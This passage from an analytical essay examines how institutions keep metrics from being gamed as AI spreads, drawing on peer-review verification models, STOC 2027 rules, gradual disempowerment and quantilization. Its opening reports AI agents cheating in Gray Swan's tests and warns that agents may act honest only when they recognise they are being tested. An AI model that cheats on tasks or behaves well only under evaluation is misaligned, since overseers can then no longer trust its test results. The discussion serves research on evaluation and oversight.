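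The experiment covered versions of one model before its safety training, so it can't show how the agents in Gray Swan's tests came to cheat. But the spread from 0.8% to 62.8% suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model and isn't an unavoidable result of using agents.

How far an institution can trust a good test result depends on why an agent cheats. If an agent cheats from habit, it will probably cheat at much the same rate on similar work whether or not anyone is scoring it, so a test on a sample of tasks is a fair guide. If it acts on beliefs about its grader, it may behave well in a test because it has guessed that honesty scores well there. Højmark and colleagues warn that a good score then no longer distinguishes aligned models, which do what their developers intend, from models whose good behavior won't carry over to other situations. Gray Swan keeps its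 test items private, which stops models from learning the answers in training but doesn't stop an agent from recognizing that it is in a test.

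## Whether correction keeps pace

The argument that AI worsens the extremal form assumes that the institution doesn't correct the problem soon enough. John and colleagues hold that using a proxy always creates pressure for it to diverge from the goal, but that it diverges only if nothing counterbalances this pressure. Institutions have several ways to counterbalance it, and AI may strengthen or weaken each one.

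### What holds a proxy in check

Limited effort is the simplest check on gaming a proxy. The Lincoln Electric Company once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. They had limited time to do this, but a program with the same incentive could continue all night. Institutions can also limit effort by paying less for the proxy. Economic models that John and colleagues review imply that the reward for an imperfect proxy should be weaker, which may explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

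Competition pressures a firm's managers to correct its metrics. If the metrics drift far from what customers will pay for, profits fall, and either the managers change the metrics or the firm fails. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal Soviet factory that customers couldn't put out of business. It made millions of flimsy nails when planners counted nails, and one immense nail when they weighed them. But competition corrects a firm only toward profit, which is itself a proxy for welfare. Correction also takes time, and John and colleagues suggest that some failures inside firms are visible only because the market hasn't yet responded to new ways of raising a metric. If AI finds such ways faster, more of them will be uncorrected at any given time.

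Audits measure the goal more directly, at greater expense, for a few cases. They can reveal honest drift as well as cheating, but to deter cheats they must be frequent or carry a heavy penalty. If a false report gains someone one point and the chance of an audit is 2%, the penalty has to exceed 50 points.

A regulator can also change the metric, usually by adding a measure of whatever people have started to neglect. The new measure has gaps too, so the regulator adds another, a pattern that biologists and economists call the "proxy treadmill". Braganza describes the harm in a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). His father worked in a hospital for many years and saw the number of administrators grow relative to medical staff, which left less time and money for treating patients.

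The people who do the work can also ignore the metric. A doctor with ten-minute appointments may give a frightened patient half an hour, even though this lowers her score. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) points out that people often stubbornly disregard even obvious optimizations, and argues that an AI model won't. This probably overstates the difference, since developers can train models to refuse instructions. Still, a company that replaces its receptionists with a scheduling program loses their habit of fitting in a worried patient.

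### How AI could strengthen correction

Manheim recommends measuring more of the goal, even crudely. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art and science don't count, and even a rough measure of art lessons reduces the pressure to cut them. The resource-limit theorem supports this advice, because maximizing a proxy drives only the unmeasured features to their minimum. A language model might read the notes of every patient in the forty clinics and flag diabetes that doctors diagnosed late, which would cost far too much for people to do.

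He also discusses three ways to make a metric harder to game, each with a cost:

- The regulator can keep the metric secret, although people tend to work it out from who gets rewarded.
- It can settle part of the metric after the work is done, such as the weights on each measure. This can look unfair, and whoever sets the weights may abuse the power.
- It can set the weights at random, which makes gaming pay less but also weakens the incentive to do good work.

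Keeping a metric secret helps only against people who would react to it. When clinics were ranked in secret, money still went to the ten-minute appointments. Random weights help more in such a case, because the selection doesn't favor the same things every year.

Cheaper checking could matter more than better metrics. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a scientific conference with three quantities:

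- R is the number of claims that arrive per year.
- C is the cost of checking one claim decisively. It equals the raw cost divided by κ, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evidence settles the matter. A proof may take months to check but has a κ near 1, while a noisy experiment has a low κ.
- B is the amount of checking that the reviewers can do per year.

The ratio Λ = RC/B is the *verification pressure*. Reviewers can check every paper while Λ is at most 1, and above that they check a share q = 1/Λ. A paper's score equals its true value if it is checked, and its true value plus an error if it isn't.

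Each author divides one unit of effort between sound work, e, and polish, 1 − e, so as to maximize

f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e),

where f is what sound work earns, with diminishing returns, and γ is how much polish pays when nobody checks. The author gives up on sound work entirely when

(1 − q) × γ ≥ f′(0),

which means that polish pays at least as much as the very first bit of sound work.

Suppose that f(e) = 2e − e², γ = 3, and the reviewers can check 600 papers a year. Suppose also that the errors vary as much as the papers' true values do. The model then gives:

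| Papers submitted | Share checked | Correlation of score and true value | Effort on sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 75% | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 1,200 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 1,800 | 33% | 0.83 | 0 |

At 1,800 papers, nobody works on getting things right, yet the scores still seem to correlate fairly well with the truth. You et al. therefore call this correlation a deceptive lagging indicator. Their formula for the correlation treats every paper's score as a blend of a checked and an unchecked score. If reviewers instead fully check a third of the papers and leave the rest unchecked, the correlation is 0.77, which still looks fairly high.

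If AI lets reviewers check 1,200 papers instead of 600, they can cover two thirds of the 1,800, and effort on sound work recovers from 0 to 0.5. But if AI also doubles γ by making polish more effective, that effort returns to 0. So the outcome depends on whether AI helps checking more than it helps polish and volume.

You et al. call collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if reviewers' capacity stays fixed while claims and polish grow exponentially. Growth in the number of claims alone is not enough to cause collapse. With γ at 1.5 in this example, authors would put a quarter of their effort into sound work even if nobody checked anything.

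They add that AI helps only if it does some checking. Using a model to predict human reviewers' scores produces more scores without raising q. A model does raise q if it reruns an experiment's code, repeats the experiment with different random seeds or searches for counterexamples. These tools can also fail. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, an AI assistant checked papers against a list of requirements, and authors could fool it with fabricated justifications.

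They also propose auditing a random sample of accepted papers and publishing the results as addenda, to correct rather than punish. Rare audits with such mild consequences would probably deter few people. Their model also assumes that a check always reveals the truth, whereas some careless laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation escaped detection by luck.

### Why checking could fall behind

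Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can check to widen. In their model, the cost of verifying a result is

cost to verify = w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but an investment may take years to fail. An expert with twice the experience halves the cost, unless she also earns twice as much.

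Experience may also become scarcer. People acquire it by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer future checkers. Experts who write down what they know create the data that trains their replacements. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms will be tempted to let AI check AI, which creates false confidence when the two systems share blind spots. The software company that doubled its pull requests had already moved in this direction.

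The gap widens partly because Catalini and colleagues define verification as the checking that still needs a person. They count any check a machine can do, such as running a test on a program, as execution, so computing power doesn't appear in the cost of verification. In the model by You and colleagues, AI directly raises the capacity to check. Neither model shows how much of an institution's checking still needs a person, which is an empirical question.

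The time t is harder to dismiss. Suppose the clinics adopt a new AI-drafted roster every week, and late diagnoses take three years to show up. The company will have adopted about 150 more rosters before it learns the first one's effects. Reading patient notes faster can't reveal complications that haven't happened yet, though it might reveal early signs of them, such as a blood test that nobody ordered.

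### When institutions no longer need people

The counterweights discussed so far rely on somebody being able to make the institution respond. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could gradually remove that need.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and administration, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. A government that neglects its people's health and schooling therefore loses revenue, and workers can strike. These pressures back up formal powers such as the vote. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human labor and thinking, each organization has a reason to use it, and any that don't use it fall behind. Eventually tax revenue and output could keep rising while most people's lives get worse. Kulveit and colleagues also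 expect the failures to reinforce one another, since a state that depends on taxes from automated companies will struggle to restrain them.

Of the four forms, this is mainly a change of regime. Economic growth used to be a fair proxy for human welfare because growth required healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative people. Past data can't show how growth and welfare would relate in an economy that didn't need such people, just as data on day schools couldn't show what happens in boarding schools.

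The argument does not require AI to have goals. Suppose a finance ministry funds any program that brings in more tax than it costs. Schooling costs $10,000 per child a year and eventually returns $15,000 in taxes on wages, so the ministry funds it. If automation cuts the return to $5,000, the ministry closes the schools under the same rule. Total revenue may still rise, because automated companies pay more tax than workers used to.

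One objection is that states already support many people they don't need, such as pensioners and people too ill to work. Pensioners vote, and voters could tax automated companies to pay for schools. A defender of the argument can answer that pensioners vote in states that still depend on other workers, so their case doesn't show what votes achieve without that dependence. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer test. Many are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, is a strong exception. This suggests institutions built beforehand can last.

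Economists might object that people will keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything, because computing power is limited and firms will use it where its advantage is greatest. They may well be right, but those jobs could pay too little to live on, or too little for a strike to have any force.

A further objection is that AI could serve ordinary people as well as institutions, for instance by helping a voter read a budget or a patient contest a bill. This would strengthen correction, so the outcome isn't settled and depends on who can afford the better systems and whether institutions have to respond to what people find.

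### The STOC 2027 rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is a recent example of an institution trying to correct itself. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports about 800 submissions each in 2025 and 2026 and forecasts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The submission list later showed 1,665 papers, even with the new rules in force.

Volume was only part of the worry, because AI now lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. Such a paper may be correct, but its author can't explain it to the people who come to the conference to learn.

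A cap of five papers per author mainly addresses the regressional form, because every extra paper gives the committee another chance to accept a weak one by mistake. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of getting in, an author who submits five has a 41% chance of at least one acceptance, and an author who submits twenty has an 88% chance. The cap may distort authorship, since a professor with many students has to choose which papers carry her name, and authors have a reason to trade places on their quotas. ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field.

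Submissions are no longer anonymous, and STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human. Naming authors addresses the adversarial form by putting their reputations at stake. It also gives reviewers a new proxy, the authors' fame, which they may rely on more when they have twice as many papers to read.

**Public submissions.** Authors must post each paper on the preprint server arXiv before the deadline, which should discourage them from submitting rushed drafts, another adversarial problem. It also lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality. But anyone can now compare the submissions with the accepted papers and see who was rejected, so cautious authors may hold back their riskier work. The server has limits too. It recently capped individual submissions, as Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*

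A strong paper used to be good evidence that its authors understood it, but AI broke that link. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* address this causal failure with a second measure. They require a video of 20 to 30 minutes with an author visible on screen, and a paper without one is treated as withdrawn. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. The video also bears on the extremal form, because AI-written papers come from a different process than the ones on which reviewers formed their judgment.

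Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This could favor fluent speakers over people with better ideas. An author could also rehearse an explanation written by AI. The committee fears that such authors can't answer questions, but a recorded talk doesn't test this. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos run to about 690 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if one member watched each video.

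**AI for everyone, with disclosure.** Letting reviewers use AI adds checking capacity, which could help against all four forms. But if authors and reviewers use the same model, the model may miss the same error twice. Disclosure lets the committee see how a paper was produced, and so what it's still evidence of. Kretschmer argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that journals and conferences should require detailed statements to protect the integrity of mathematics. But Fortnow expects in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that people will word disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge researchers, which would be another case of the adversarial form.

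Much of the pressure on STOC comes from universities that hire by publication record. Fortnow endorses a proposal by theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onward, and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. This would reduce the reward for volume. A candidate with thirty papers could still pick the best three, so the committee may overrate prolific candidates, but far less than if it counted all thirty.

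STOC adopted its rules within one annual cycle and calls them experiments. Nobody yet knows how well they work, because STOC will not tell authors its decisions until February 1, 2027. FOCS, its sister conference, is still asking its community what to change. The *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, closes on January 4, 2027.

### Choosing at random among the best

An institution can also correct in advance by optimizing less. Manheim suggests using a metric as a standard to meet rather than a quantity to maximize, for instance by paying salespeople a bonus for reaching a sales figure instead of for every extra sale. But limits can become targets. He cites airlines, which responded to a cap on crews' duty hours by scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible.

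*Quantilization*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits selection more precisely. The chooser ranks a pool of ordinary options by the proxy and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1%. With a 1% cutoff, each option in that group is 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from the whole pool. So anything that would happen with probability p under a random draw happens with probability at most 100p.

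Suppose a program drafts staff rosters much as the clinics' managers would, and one draft in 100,000 is dangerous. Picking at random from the top-scoring 1% of drafts gives a dangerous roster at most once in a thousand times, even if nobody has noticed what makes it dangerous. If dangerous rosters happen to score highest, picking the highest-scoring of 100,000 drafts gives a dangerous one about 63% of the time.

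This approach assumes that the pool is mostly safe, and the risk adds up with each new roster. Choosing one every week could bring a 5% chance of at least one dangerous roster in a year. If next year's pool is modeled on the rosters chosen this year, the pool drifts and the limit is no longer based on what managers used to do.

Quantilization also reduces the number of appointments. Suppose the draft rosters average 100 appointments a day with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 100,000 would offer about 122, and a random pick from the top 1% about 113. If rivals use the best roster and competition lowers the price per appointment until they just break even, a quantilizing company with the same costs will lose about 7% of those costs every year. It may go out of business before its rivals' patients develop any complications.

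Even if every company quantilized, the market could undo some of the restraint. Picking at random from the top 1% of rosters applies 6.6 bits of selection. If 1,000 companies did this and only the most profitable survived, the market would add another 10 bits, and the surviving roster would be about as extreme as the best of 100,000. A regulator could remove the price disadvantage by holding all companies to the same limit, but it would also have to stop them from copying the company that happened to draw the most profitable roster.
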